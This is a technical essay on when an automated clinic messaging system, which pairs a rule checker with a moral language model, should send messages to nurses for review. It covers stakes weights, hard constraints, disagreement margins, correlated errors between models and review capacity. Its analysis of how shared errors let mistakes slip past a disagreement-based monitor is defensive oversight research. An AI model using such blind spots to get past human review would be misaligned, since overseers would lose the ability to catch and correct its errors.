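Lonkar sorts the fields in a financial document into five classes, from cosmetic (C0) to critical for safety, compliance or law (C4). The class depends on what the field is for. A date may be C2 in a search index and C4 if it sets a filing deadline. An organisation should set its weights before looking at test results, and a universal set would give "false precision".

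A clinic could adapt this by having nurses, privacy staff and some patients consider each type of message twice, once as wrongly sent and once as wrongly withheld. Nobody has tested the following steps as a procedure.

1. **Severity.** Name the worst outcome that could realistically follow, and use it to choose a starting tier.
2. **Reversibility.** Move up a tier if nobody could undo the harm. The clinic can send a withheld reminder an hour later, but it cannot make a former partner forget an address. An error that nobody would notice belongs here too, because nobody would correct it.
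3. **Number of people.** Count everyone the error would harm, including relatives named in the message.
4. **Consent.** Move up a tier if the people at risk have not agreed to it. A patient who signs up for text reminders accepts a small chance that one goes astray, but a sister whose illness the patient mentions has accepted nothing.
5. **Waiting.** Estimate the harm done while the case is in the queue.

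If harms simply add up across people, enough misdirected reminders are as bad as a death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, typically refuse to let many minor claims outweigh a much weightier one. A clinic that agrees could let the number of people affected raise a case's weight within its tier, but never move a trivial harm into the top tier.

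The harm of waiting affects the two defaults differently. If the default is to send and the system holds the message for review, the delay adds to the burden of review. If $L = 10$ and the delay does as much harm as two reviews, the threshold falls from 85% to 65%, because sending the message is often better than holding it.

If the default is to withhold, the message would not have gone out without a review, so the delay instead reduces the harm a review can prevent. Suppose the clinic is 90% sure it should withhold an overdose warning with $L = 100$. A prompt review prevents an expected 10 units of harm and has a downside of 6, counting the nurse's possible mistakes. If half the harm has happened by the time the nurse looks, the review prevents only 5, which is less than the downside. The remedy is to move such cases up the queue, since a late review may not be worth doing.

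### Coarse tiers, and what happens when the weight is wrong

A clinic could use three tiers, with weights of 5, 20 and 100, or give every message its own score. A continuous score avoids abrupt jumps between tiers, but staff would have to defend the difference between a 60 and a 70. The next table shows how much an error in the weight matters.

| True weight | Right threshold | Threshold if the weight is half what it should be | Threshold if the weight is double |
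|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 55% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | 85% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 94% | 93% | 94.5% |

For the messages with the most at stake, where people will find it hardest to agree on a weight, halving or doubling the weight barely changes the threshold, so coarse tiers lose little accuracy. Extra precision is more useful for ordinary messages. This depends on reviewers making some mistakes. If they were perfect, the acceptable risk would be $1/L$, and doubling the weight $L$ would halve it.

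Putting a case in the wrong tier does more damage. Suppose the system treats an overdose as a reminder, and its default action is 80% likely to be right. It acts without review, and the expected loss is 20 instead of 6, a difference of 14. If it treats a reminder as an overdose, and the default is 90% likely to be right, the unnecessary review adds 0.75 to the expected loss. One overdose in the bottom tier is about as bad as 19 reminders in the top one. When staff are unsure, they should choose the higher tier, unless the type of message is so common that the extra reviews would be more than the nurses can handle.

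The source of the weight also matters. If a language model assigns the tier from the patient's text, "I took two and feel a bit sleepy" may get a low tier for the same reason that the moral model detects no danger in it. Looking up the drug in the prescription record would give a more independent tier.

Raising the weight on an error eventually stops changing how many cases are reviewed. Yu and colleagues varied the weight on a missed warm day so that it counted as much as anywhere from 1 to 500 reviews. At a weight of 5, review gave a slightly higher total loss than leaving everything to the classifier, but at 10 the loss was 19% lower. The share of days reviewed rose from 1.7% to 44.0% and then levelled off. About 45% of the days were actually cool, so by then the policy was probably reviewing almost every day that the classifier called cool.

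Even with good weights, an average can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Lonkar proves that a system can have a better weighted score than another and still be worse on a critical item. It therefore sets a separate limit on the error rate for each critical item. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit of, say, one in a thousand, an organisation needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error. A clinic with a few overdose messages a week would take many years to collect that many, which is a good reason to send that whole tier to a nurse.

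### Whether a hard constraint has a price

Large weights can also let a remote possibility settle a decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes a rescue robot that is 99% confident in utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to a theory with an absolute duty to save lives. The stakes are much higher under the second theory, so its 1% can outweigh the other 99%. A clinic that assigned a weight of a million to breaking some rule would have a similar problem. If the clinic means that nothing could justify breaking the rule, it could make the rule a hard constraint instead.

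Suppose the clinic must never give a patient's address to anyone a court has ordered to stay away from that patient. A man writes that his child is ill at the patient's home and he needs the address. The rule checker forbids the reply, and the moral model approves it.

One view is that no benefit can justify breaking a true prohibition, so the model's approval should not open it to override. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason that doesn't depend on any moral theory. If an AI system concludes that it should do something terrible, the system is much more likely to be faulty than right. Suppose disclosure is justified in one such request in 1,000, and the model approves all of those along with 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of its approvals are then correct. A dangerous ex-partner might well also invent a story about a sick child to get the disclosure.

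Giving nurses the power to waive the rule would weaken it too, because anyone with a moving story can get a dangerous request to a nurse, and nurses may wrongly approve some of these requests, say 5%.

The opposing view is that systems misapply rules and people must be able to correct them. Anthropic uses hard constraints for a few high-stakes behaviors in its Claude models, but in presenting the constitution that guides those models, it warns that specific rules can "be applied poorly in unanticipated situations". The clinic's checker might match a different man with the same name, or rely on an order that a court has since lifted. If disagreements about hard constraints never reach a person, nobody will find these errors.

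Barrington's argument about what the system may do on its own is convincing, but it doesn't rule out human review. A 9% chance that the model is right is more than enough to justify a review when a wrong refusal could do serious harm.

### Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

Even a rule that no benefit can outweigh needs a policy on risk, because the system is rarely certain that the rule applies. Huemer (2010) considers three such policies in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* and objects to all of them.

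- Forbid any action with the slightest chance of breaking the rule. Almost every action has some such chance, so this forbids nearly everything.
- Forbid only actions that are certain to break the rule. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule never applies.
- Forbid actions whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds a limit. Two actions can then each be permissible although doing both is not.

Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) illustrates a problem with setting a limit on the acceptable risk of wrongdoing. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting them will prevent it. Killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but the skiers may be acting on purpose. Suppose each has a 6% chance of being innocent, and shooting is permissible if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%. Shooting each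 skier separately is then permissible, but killing both with one bullet is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6%. It would be odd for the number of bullets to make this difference.

This is a practical problem for an automated system because it applies the same limit repeatedly. If each of 50 independent messages has a 6% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 95%.

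Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), defend limits by applying them to each person separately, in this case to the risk each skier faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objections that the puzzle returns when one person faces several risks, and that the approach implies it is better to expose many people to a risk just under the limit than one person to a risk just over it.

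Another objection is that any limit seems arbitrary. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) answers this by deriving a limit from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of rightness and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this rules out an action that is at least 50% likely to break an absolute rule when a safe alternative exists. But that limit is too high for a clinic, which could hardly release an address if there were a 49% chance that the recipient was dangerous.

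Barrington proposes rounding expected breaches instead. Suppose each breach counts as 1 and the system rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 4% chance of exposing one patient rounds to zero, so the system weighs the ordinary benefits and drawbacks. A 4% chance of exposing ten patients counts as 0.4, so the rule blocks it. To prevent small risks from accumulating, the rounding can become finer once the system has taken some risk. The clinic could keep a tally of the risk taken for each patient.

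An absolute rule can also be expressed in numbers. Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate such a rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving lives can then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one.

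Assigning a number to a breach need not let benefits override the rule, provided those benefits are capped. Without a cap, a large enough benefit always outweighs the breach. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) gives a related warning that a limit which depends on an action's benefits could soon amount to an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

The clinic can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing its hard constraints carefully. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that "comply with shutdown" is easier to treat as absolute than "do not kill". A robot forbidden to kill might refuse to fetch coffee by car because any drive could kill someone, but it is usually clear whether a shutdown order applies. The address rule is also narrow, since most of the clinic's messages contain no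 address and go to nobody named in a court order. The clinic can therefore be very strict about the few messages that might break it, which would not work with a broad rule like "never harm a patient".

### Letting reviewers correct a rule but not waive it

European human rights law offers a compromise between the two views. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and the European Court of Human Rights calls this right absolute. Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an 'absolute right'?*, distinguishes the specification of such a right, meaning what it covers, from its applicability, meaning whether anything can justify overriding it. A court can debate whether treatment was bad enough to count as degrading, but once it decides that it was, no benefit can excuse it. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), the court applied this principle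 to police who had threatened a kidnapper with torture to find an 11-year-old boy.

In the clinic, a nurse could decide whether the man asking for the address is the one named in the order and whether the order is still in force, but could not decide that the child's illness justifies telling him anyway. If the nurse can't confirm who he is, the address stays private.

The stakes formula is still useful here because it can assign a weight to the review without assigning one to the breach. Suppose the checker is 85% sure it has matched the right man, and wrongly refusing an innocent father has a weight of 20. The threshold is 90%, so the case goes to a nurse. The weight determines only whether the nurse looks at the case.

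The main weakness is that a reviewer can waive the rule while pretending to correct it. A sympathetic nurse might decide that naming the street without the house number isn't really giving an address. Mavronicola, too, treats the two questions as distinct but says they can affect each other. The clinic could require the nurse to record the fact that takes the case outside the rule, such as a different date of birth. It could also hide the reason for the request, so that the nurse judges whether the rule applies without knowing what depends on the answer. Neither safeguard has a track record in AI escalation.

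The compromise also leaves a gap when the rule clearly applies and following it would be disastrous. Often there is another way to help. The nurse can phone the patient about the sick child, or send an ambulance, without telling the man anything. When there is no alternative, the compromise allows the harm, which is a strong reason to keep the list of hard constraints short. The consent rule in the dangerous-dose case doesn't belong on that list, because the law allows an exception. A nurse reviewing that case should be free to break the clinic's rule and warn the caregiver.

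## Choosing the disagreement margin

The confidence threshold and the stakes weight require estimating how likely the default action is to be right. The disagreement margin needs only the two modules' scores, if they are on the same scale. A convenient scale is the probability that the action is impermissible. A moral model that gives a message a 0.90 chance of being acceptable scores it 0.10 on this scale. The rule checker's score can come from the system's uncertainty about whether a rule applies.

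If the rule checker scores the dangerous-dose message at 0.95 and the model scores it at 0.10, the gap is 0.85. The system escalates when the gap is at least as large as the margin.

### Opposite verdicts, a minimum gap, or both

Suppose each module forbids any message it scores above 0.5. If the rule checker gives a message 0.90 and the model gives it 0.60, the scores differ by 0.30, but both modules forbid the message. Scores of 0.65 and 0.35 also differ by 0.30, but one module forbids the message and the other permits it. The table shows whether each of three possible triggers would send the message to human review for these two pairs of scores and two others, using a margin of 0.30.

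| Rule checker | Moral model | Gap | Opposite verdicts | Minimum gap | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Act | Escalate | Act |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Escalate | Act | Act |

If a minimum gap between the two modules' scores is the only criterion, a message scored 0.99 and 0.69 is escalated even though both modules forbid it, while one scored 0.55 and 0.55 is not, even though neither module is confident. The modules differ only in confidence on the first message, which is a matter for the confidence threshold.

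Requiring both conditions avoids this, but it drops pairs like 0.52 and 0.48. When two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5 with a small gap between them, both must be close to 0.5, which means both modules have low confidence. The combined trigger is therefore safe only if a separate confidence threshold sends those cases to review. If the rule checker returns only yes or no, opposite verdicts always differ by at least 0.5, so a margin below 0.5 has no effect.

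The cut-off of 0.5 is also appropriate only if both kinds of error are equally bad. With the weights used earlier for an appointment reminder (5 for wrongly withholding it, 20 for wrongly sending it), withholding is better once the chance that the message is impermissible exceeds 20%. Scores of 0.65 and 0.35 then lead to the same action. For an overdose warning, with weights of 100 and 10, the cut-off is about 91%, so scores of 0.95 and 0.85 lead to opposite actions, but a margin of 0.30 would not send the case to review. A clinic that weights errors unequally should compare the actions that the scores lead to before it checks the gap between the scores.

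### How wide to make the margin

A wider margin means fewer reviews and more missed conflicts. To measure this tradeoff, the clinic could review all 326 daily disagreements for a few weeks and sort them by the size of the gap. The figures below are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier assumption that nurses override about one default in twenty.

| Gap | Disagreements a day | Overrides | Reviews per override |
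|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 60 | 7 | About 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 70 | 4 | About 18 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 90 | 3 | 30 |
| Under 0.3 | 106 | 2 | 53 |

Without a margin, nurses do 326 reviews and miss nothing. A margin of 0.5 cuts this to 130 reviews and misses five conflicts, and a margin of 0.7 cuts it to 60 and misses nine. If nurses are always right, a band is worth reviewing when one error is worse than doing the number of reviews in the last column. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the margin should be 0.5. If it is as bad as 100, there should be no margin, and if it is only as bad as 5, even the cases with the widest gaps aren't worth reviewing. Overdose warnings and reminders therefore need different margins.

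The margin is useful only if overrides become more common as the gap grows. If the clinic's log showed the same override rate in every band, using the margin would be no better than dropping cases at random, and the clinic should use another signal to choose which ones to drop.

### What disagreement adds to confidence

A model's confidence comes from the same process as its verdict, so a model that misreads a patient's slang may be both wrong and confident. A second module that works differently might still reach a different verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests a version of this idea by measuring how improbable one model's answer is according to another model. In 14 of 15 comparisons on a set of school mathematics problems, this measure identified the answers that needed a stronger model better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

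The most useful comparison for a review queue comes from aviation. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to decide whether the aircraft itself was the main problem in a safety report. One classifier read the reporter's account and another read a short synopsis by a NASA analyst. The researchers ranked about 17,800 reports for review in two ways, by disagreement between the classifiers and by the synopsis classifier's confidence, lowest first. They then counted how many of the synopsis classifier's errors each ranking caught. The ranges cover three training runs.

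| Share of reports reviewed | Errors caught, disagreement first | Errors caught, lowest confidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24–26% | 19–20% |
| 10% | 41–43% | 35–36% |
| 20% | 64–66% | 58–60% |
| 30% | 78–79% | 73–74% |

Ranking reports by disagreement caught more errors than ranking them by confidence at every review budget from 1% to 30%. The classifiers gave opposite answers on 11.3% of reports, and the whole advantage came from roughly the first 11% of the queue. At that point, the disagreement ranking had caught 43–45% of the errors and the confidence ranking 38–39%. Between 11% and 30%, each ranking caught about another 35% of the errors. These results give some support for requiring opposite verdicts and leaving the remaining cases to the confidence threshold.

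Both classifiers were learned models, so the study doesn't show how well a rule checker would work in place of one of them. Ihshaish and colleagues also balanced the data so that half the reports were about aircraft problems, so the 11.3% can't be used to estimate a real workload. They call the analysis exploratory. The analysts who wrote the synopses also assigned the correct labels.

Low confidence is sometimes a better signal than disagreement. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked errors in a sentiment classifier by several measures of uncertainty. Low confidence did about as well as the more elaborate measures. The simplest measure of disagreement, the share of repeated predictions that differed from the most common one, did worst. Those predictions came from a few saved versions of a model, which probably make many of the same mistakes. This measure also ignores how confident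 each prediction was.

A second model also makes its own mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had some models review the output of others and, using an unvalidated keyword search, attributed 9.4% of false alarms to the reviewers' own biases. Most of these false alarms claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. Strong reviewer models scored somewhat better than the same-model baseline, but the weakest did no better. In the clinic, a poor moral model would fill the review queue with its own errors, and nurses would spend their time confirming that the rule was right.

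Selecting cases by confidence can also cost less than selecting them by disagreement. In the cascade that Li and colleagues tested, the expensive judge reads only the cases on which the cheaper judge is unsure, whereas comparing verdicts would require running both judges on every case. The clinic already runs both modules on every message, so comparing their verdicts adds no cost.

### Errors that both modules make

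Disagreement reveals an error only when one module is wrong and the other is right. Suppose the rule checker is wrong in 5% of cases and the moral model in 8%, meaning that a nurse would decide otherwise. If the errors are independent, both modules are wrong in 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of cases. The checker alone is wrong in 4.6% and the model alone in 7.6%, so the two disagree in 12.2% of cases. Those disagreements include 92% of the checker's errors (4.6 of 5 percentage points).

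Now suppose that the checker and the model are both wrong in 3% of cases, with their individual error rates unchanged. The checker alone is wrong in 2% of cases and the model alone in 5%, so disagreement falls to 7% and exposes only 40% of the checker's errors. The table applies this to a clinic that sends 2,000 messages a day and reviews every disagreement.

| Both wrong together | Disagreement rate | Checker's errors exposed | Reviews a day | Shared errors a day |
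|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 12.2% | 92% | 244 | 8 |
| 3% | 7% | 40% | 140 | 60 |
| 5% (the maximum) | 3% | 0% | 60 | 100 |

When shared errors rise from 0.4% to 3% of cases, the nurses' queue shrinks by more than 40%, but the number of errors that nobody sees rises from 8 a day to 60. The modules then disagree on 7% of cases. Two modules with independent errors in 3% and 4.25% of cases would also disagree 7% of the time, but they would share fewer than three errors a day. A shorter queue can therefore mean either that the modules have improved or that they share more errors, and the clinic can tell which only by checking some of the cases on which the modules agree. Lowering the margin won't help, because two modules that are both wrong may have no gap between them.

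Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the modules' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

$$\text{share exposed} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{\min(p_1, p_2)}.$$

The share exposed refers to the errors of the more accurate module. In the 3% example, the correlation is about 0.44.

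### How often AI models fail together

An exposure of 40% is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured. They tested pairs drawn from 15 language models on whether the models accepted false claims, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. On average, a second model's disagreement exposed 39% of the more accurate model's errors with one kind of classifier and 43% with the other.

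Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one kind of classifier, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, shared errors rose slightly. According to Gorbett and colleagues, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest would have occurred by chance because each model was often wrong. This may not hold in a clinic with more accurate modules. In the 3% example, 0.4 points would occur by chance and the other 2.6 come from correlation, so making the modules more independent could reduce shared errors considerably.

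Several other studies also find that models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more of it between more accurate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates how many independent judges $k$ correlated ones are worth as

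$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges were worth about 2.2. By the same formula, two modules with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.4.

Confident errors are the most troubling because a confidence threshold lets them through. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied JEV, the cheap judge in the cascade above, and a similar model called the Decider, both of which return only probabilities. For each judge, the researchers took the 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings and checked whether three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer.

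| Judge that made the error | Verdicts repeating it | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they allow for each model's general tendency to give that particular wrong answer. Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. Even so, Rao and Callison-Burch had expected JEV and the language models to err in different places because they work quite differently. Passing JEV's doubtful cases to one of the three language models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

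Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a model can keep giving the same wrong answer, and that confident errors recur across models from different companies.

### How a rule checker comes to share the model's errors

These studies all compare learned models with one another. A checker that looks up a consent form shares no training data with the moral model, so its errors may well be more independent. Nobody seems to have measured the error correlation for such a pair. But the clinic's two modules could still fail together in at least three ways.

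The simplest cause of shared errors is an incorrect input that both modules use, such as a record of consent that the patient has since withdrawn. A few bad records can cause most of the shared errors. If a wrong record caused both modules to err in 2.9% of cases and their other errors were independent, they would both be wrong in 3% of cases, as in the example above. Better rules or a better model would not remove the errors caused by wrong records.

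Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that limits a learned driver's throttle, brakes and steering. The guard can act only on what the car's sensors report. It does better than the learned driver on some unfamiliar obstacles because it also uses radar, which can detect objects that the camera system fails to recognize. The clinic could likewise give one module an input that the other lacks, such as the log of patients' telephone calls. Separate inputs only partly solve the problem, though. The two aviation classifiers used different texts and were still wrong in 6.9% of the cases on which they agreed. Those shared errors made up about half of the better classifier's errors.

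A second route is a learned component inside the rule checker. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn people's comments on moral conflicts into weighted logical statements, and a solver then finds the most consistent verdict. The solver guarantees that the logic is sound, but it works from whatever statements and weights the language model produced. If a clinic used one language model both to decide whether "look in on your mother" reveals health information and to judge the message morally, a single misreading could produce two matching verdicts.

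The third is training data. Suppose the clinic trained its moral model on past decisions, most of which staff made by following the consent rule. The model would also learn to withhold overdose warnings, so the missing exception would no longer cause a disagreement. Training on nurses' decisions in reviewed cases is safer because those include times when a nurse broke the rule. Rao and Callison-Burch mention a similar link between judges. The Decider's training code takes some labels from a close relative of one of the language models that repeated its errors, though they can't say how much this contributed.

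### Keeping the gap or pooling the scores

Instead of using the gap, a designer could pool the two scores into one probability and apply the confidence threshold to that. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right pooling rule depends on how the sources are related. The table applies three of their pooling rules to the dangerous-dose message, with scores of 0.95 and 0.10.

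| How the sources are related | Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each score is right under one of two equally likely readings of the case | Average the probabilities | 0.525 |
| The scores rest on independent evidence about the same case | Multiply the odds | 0.68 |
| As in the previous row, but each source doubles its log-odds | Average the log-odds | 0.59 |

A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds gives 19 to 9, or a probability of 0.68. This is correct if both sources start from even odds before any evidence. Otherwise, the designer has to divide the product by the starting odds once, because multiplying counts them twice.

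It is easy to choose the wrong pooling rule without noticing. All three rules give a probability above 50% exactly when the two scores add up to more than 1, so they always produce the same verdict at a 50% cut-off, and a clinic that tested only the accuracy of those verdicts would see no difference. The difference appears when the clinic uses the probability to decide whether to review a case. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that applies Chow's rule to the pooled probability of a fault, and measured each pooling rule's excess cost over perfect foresight. With independent sources and a review costing a fifth as much as a fault, multiplying the odds gave the lowest possible excess cost, 0.165 per case, while a mismatched rule gave 0.182, about 10% more. When a review cost half as much as a fault, the rules had equal excess costs.

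Multiplying the odds when averaging is correct can be worse than the opposite mistake. It gave probabilities that scored worse than answering 50% every time. Multiplying also goes wrong when the sources share evidence. Two scores of 0.8 from independent evidence justify a combined probability of 0.94, but if both come from the same consent form, it should stay at 0.8. When Tammet and colleagues let the sources share half their evidence, no single weight on the log-odds recovered the right probability. To pool well, the clinic would therefore need to know how much its modules overlap, which it would also need to know to estimate their shared errors.

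Pooling also hides the disagreement between the modules. Scores of 0.95 and 0.10 average to 0.525, and so do 0.53 and 0.52. In the first case the rule probably lacks an exception, and in the second both modules are uncertain. The pooling rules also assume that both scores estimate the same thing. The clinic's modules estimate whether the policy forbids an action and whether people would accept it, so the average isn't the probability of anything the clinic cares about.

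The gap isn't a probability, so the cost formulas can't use it directly. The best solution is probably to add the gap, and whether the verdicts are opposite, to the inputs of the estimator that the clinic trains on past reviews. Pooling may still improve the default action. In the aviation study, averaging the two classifiers' probabilities raised the F1 score by 0.005 to 0.013 over the better classifier alone. When the two disagreed on a report, the better classifier was right only about half the time.

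## Fitting the trigger to the reviewers' capacity

The clinic can use the stakes weight and the estimated chance that a nurse would keep the default action to estimate how much loss reviewing each disagreement would prevent on average. It can then rank the cases by that amount and review them from the top until a review would no longer prevent any loss or the nurses run out of time.

### One ranking instead of three cut-offs

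With $p$, $L$ and $c$ as before and a reviewer who is always right, the expected saving from a review is

$$S = (1-p)L - c.$$

The disagreement margin has no separate cut-off here, because the gap between the two modules' scores is already an input to $p$. The table ranks five invented cases, with $c = 1$.

| Case | Default action | Chance the default is wrong | $L$ | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
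| Overdose warning to a caregiver | Withhold | 30% | 100 | 29 |
| Overdose warning, but the records suggest a normal dose | Withhold | 4% | 100 | 3 |
| Reminder to a relative | Send | 15% | 20 | 2 |
| Reminder to a relative, consent unclear | Withhold | 50% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reminder to a relative, no consent | Withhold | 10% | 5 | −0.5 |

The system's confidence is lowest for the fourth case, so a trigger that used confidence alone would put that case first. Here it ranks below an overdose warning, even though the system has 96% confidence that the warning should be withheld. The fifth case isn't worth a review even if a nurse is available.

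If the nurses have time for only two of these cases, the minimum expected loss that a review must prevent rises to between 3 and 4, because reviewing the second case would prevent an expected loss of 4 and reviewing the third would prevent only 3. If the minimum is 3.5, the confidence threshold falls from 80% to 30% for cases with $L = 5$, from 95% to 82.5% for $L = 20$, and from 99% to 96.5% for $L = 100$. On a busy day the clinic therefore gives up most of its reviews of minor cases and almost none of its reviews of overdoses.

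In their river-temperature study, Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking gives the lowest expected cost for any limit on the number of reviews, provided the estimates are right. Because cases are reviewed in order from largest to smallest expected saving, each further review is expected to save no more than the one before it. A clinic can use this to decide whether to hire. If the last case reviewed today had an expected saving of 3, another hour of nurse time, enough for 20 reviews at three minutes each, would be expected to save at most 60.

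When estimates are imperfect, the best method can depend on how many cases reviewers can check. Yu and colleagues used several methods to rank days by expected saving. A model trained on the raw weather and river data did best when reviewers checked 5% to 10% of days, Chow's rule at 15% to 20%, and another confidence-based method at 30% to 50%. The clinic should compare estimators at the number of reviews its nurses can do, and treat that number as a maximum. Yu and colleagues required every method to use its full review quota, and larger quotas raised some methods' costs because the extra reviews cost more than they saved.

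### One day with 10,000 cases

Consider an invented example in which a network of clinics sends 10,000 messages in a day and the two modules disagree on 600 of them. The default action is wrong in 60 of the 600, and nurses would change it. Ten of these errors are severe, with a loss of 100 each, and 50 are ordinary, with a loss of 5 each. Both modules also make the same ordinary error in 20 other cases, which no trigger based on disagreement can find. Each review adds a loss of 1, and we assume for now that nurses never make mistakes.

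With no review, the day's loss is 10 × 100 + 50 × 5 + 20 × 5 = 1,350. The table compares this with the totals under three triggers. Each total includes the reviews, the missed conflicts and the 100 lost to shared errors.

| Trigger | Reviews | Nurse time | Missed conflicts | Severe missed conflicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | None | 60 | 10 | 1,350 |
| All disagreements | 600 | 30 hours | 0 | 0 | 700 |
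| The 200 widest margins | 200 | 10 hours | 15 | 4 | 755 |
| The 200 highest stakes-weighted savings | 200 | 10 hours | 18 | 1 | 485 |

The stakes-weighted trigger misses more conflicts than the other two review policies but costs the least. It misses 17 ordinary conflicts, which cost 85 in total, and one severe conflict, which costs 100, for a total of 185. The margin trigger misses only 11 ordinary conflicts, but it also misses four severe ones, which alone cost 400. A manager who compared the triggers only by the number of missed conflicts would therefore choose a more costly one.

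The 200 stakes-weighted reviews prevent a loss of 1,065, or about 5.3 each. Reviewing the other 400 disagreements would prevent only another 185, less than half of what those reviews cost. If the first 200 cases are instead those with the widest margins, reviewing the remaining 400 would prevent another 455, more than those reviews cost. A clinic that can rank cases only by margin should therefore continue past the first 200 if it has the staff.

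The result depends on how heavily a severe error is weighted. The stakes-weighted trigger beats the margin trigger as long as that weight is above 10, the weight of two ordinary errors. Above 315, reviewing everything becomes the best policy, because missing even one severe conflict is then worse than doing 400 mostly pointless reviews.

Reviewing everything also requires 30 hours of nurse time. If the network has only ten hours and its nurses take the 600 cases in order of arrival, they will review a third of them and catch about 20 of the 60 conflicts. That brings the total cost to about 1,133, far more than under either trigger that selects 200 cases. A policy of escalating every disagreement can easily lead to this result when nobody has checked whether the nurses have enough time.

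### When cases arrive one at a time

A daily ranking requires the clinic to have all of the day's cases at once, but an overdose message may arrive at four in the afternoon, after the nurses have spent their time on reminders. The clinic could instead set a fixed threshold for review based on a typical day, but nurses would then get too much work on busy days and too little on quiet ones.

Content moderators have the same problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use to choose posts for human review, because the numbers of posts and reviewers both vary. Under the paper's rule, a post joins the queue only if the loss that a review could prevent, multiplied by a constant, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. That number stands for the delay the new post would impose on later ones. If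 the constant were 2, a reminder with an expected loss of 2.5 would join only while fewer than five similar cases were waiting, and an overdose warning with an expected loss of 30 would join while fewer than 60 were.

Lykouris and Weng measure how much more loss a policy incurs than a benchmark with the same limited staff. As posts stay visible for longer, this excess loss grows at least in proportion to that time if either the AI or the human reviewers handle every post, but no faster than its square root under their rule. They prove these results for a model in which reviewers always find the truth, though the rule also did better than fixed thresholds in simulations.

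A clinic could use Lykouris and Weng's rule for adding cases to the review queue, but not their rule for choosing which to review next. That rule always picks the type of post with the most cases waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review. In a clinic, this could leave a single overdose warning waiting behind many reminders. The clinic should instead start with the cases where the benefit of review shrinks fastest with delay.

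The clinic also needs to leave some of the nurse's time free. Suppose a nurse takes three minutes per case on average. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and review times, a new case waits an average of about three minutes if the nurse is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80% busy, and 57 minutes at 95%. A schedule that uses nearly every minute of the nurse's day therefore delays urgent cases unless they jump the queue.

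### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

So far we have assumed that the 600th review of the day is as good as the first. The proof by Yu and colleagues also depends on this assumption, because it treats the saving from each review as independent of the others. If nurses review less well the more reviews they do, each unnecessary review also makes later reviews less valuable.

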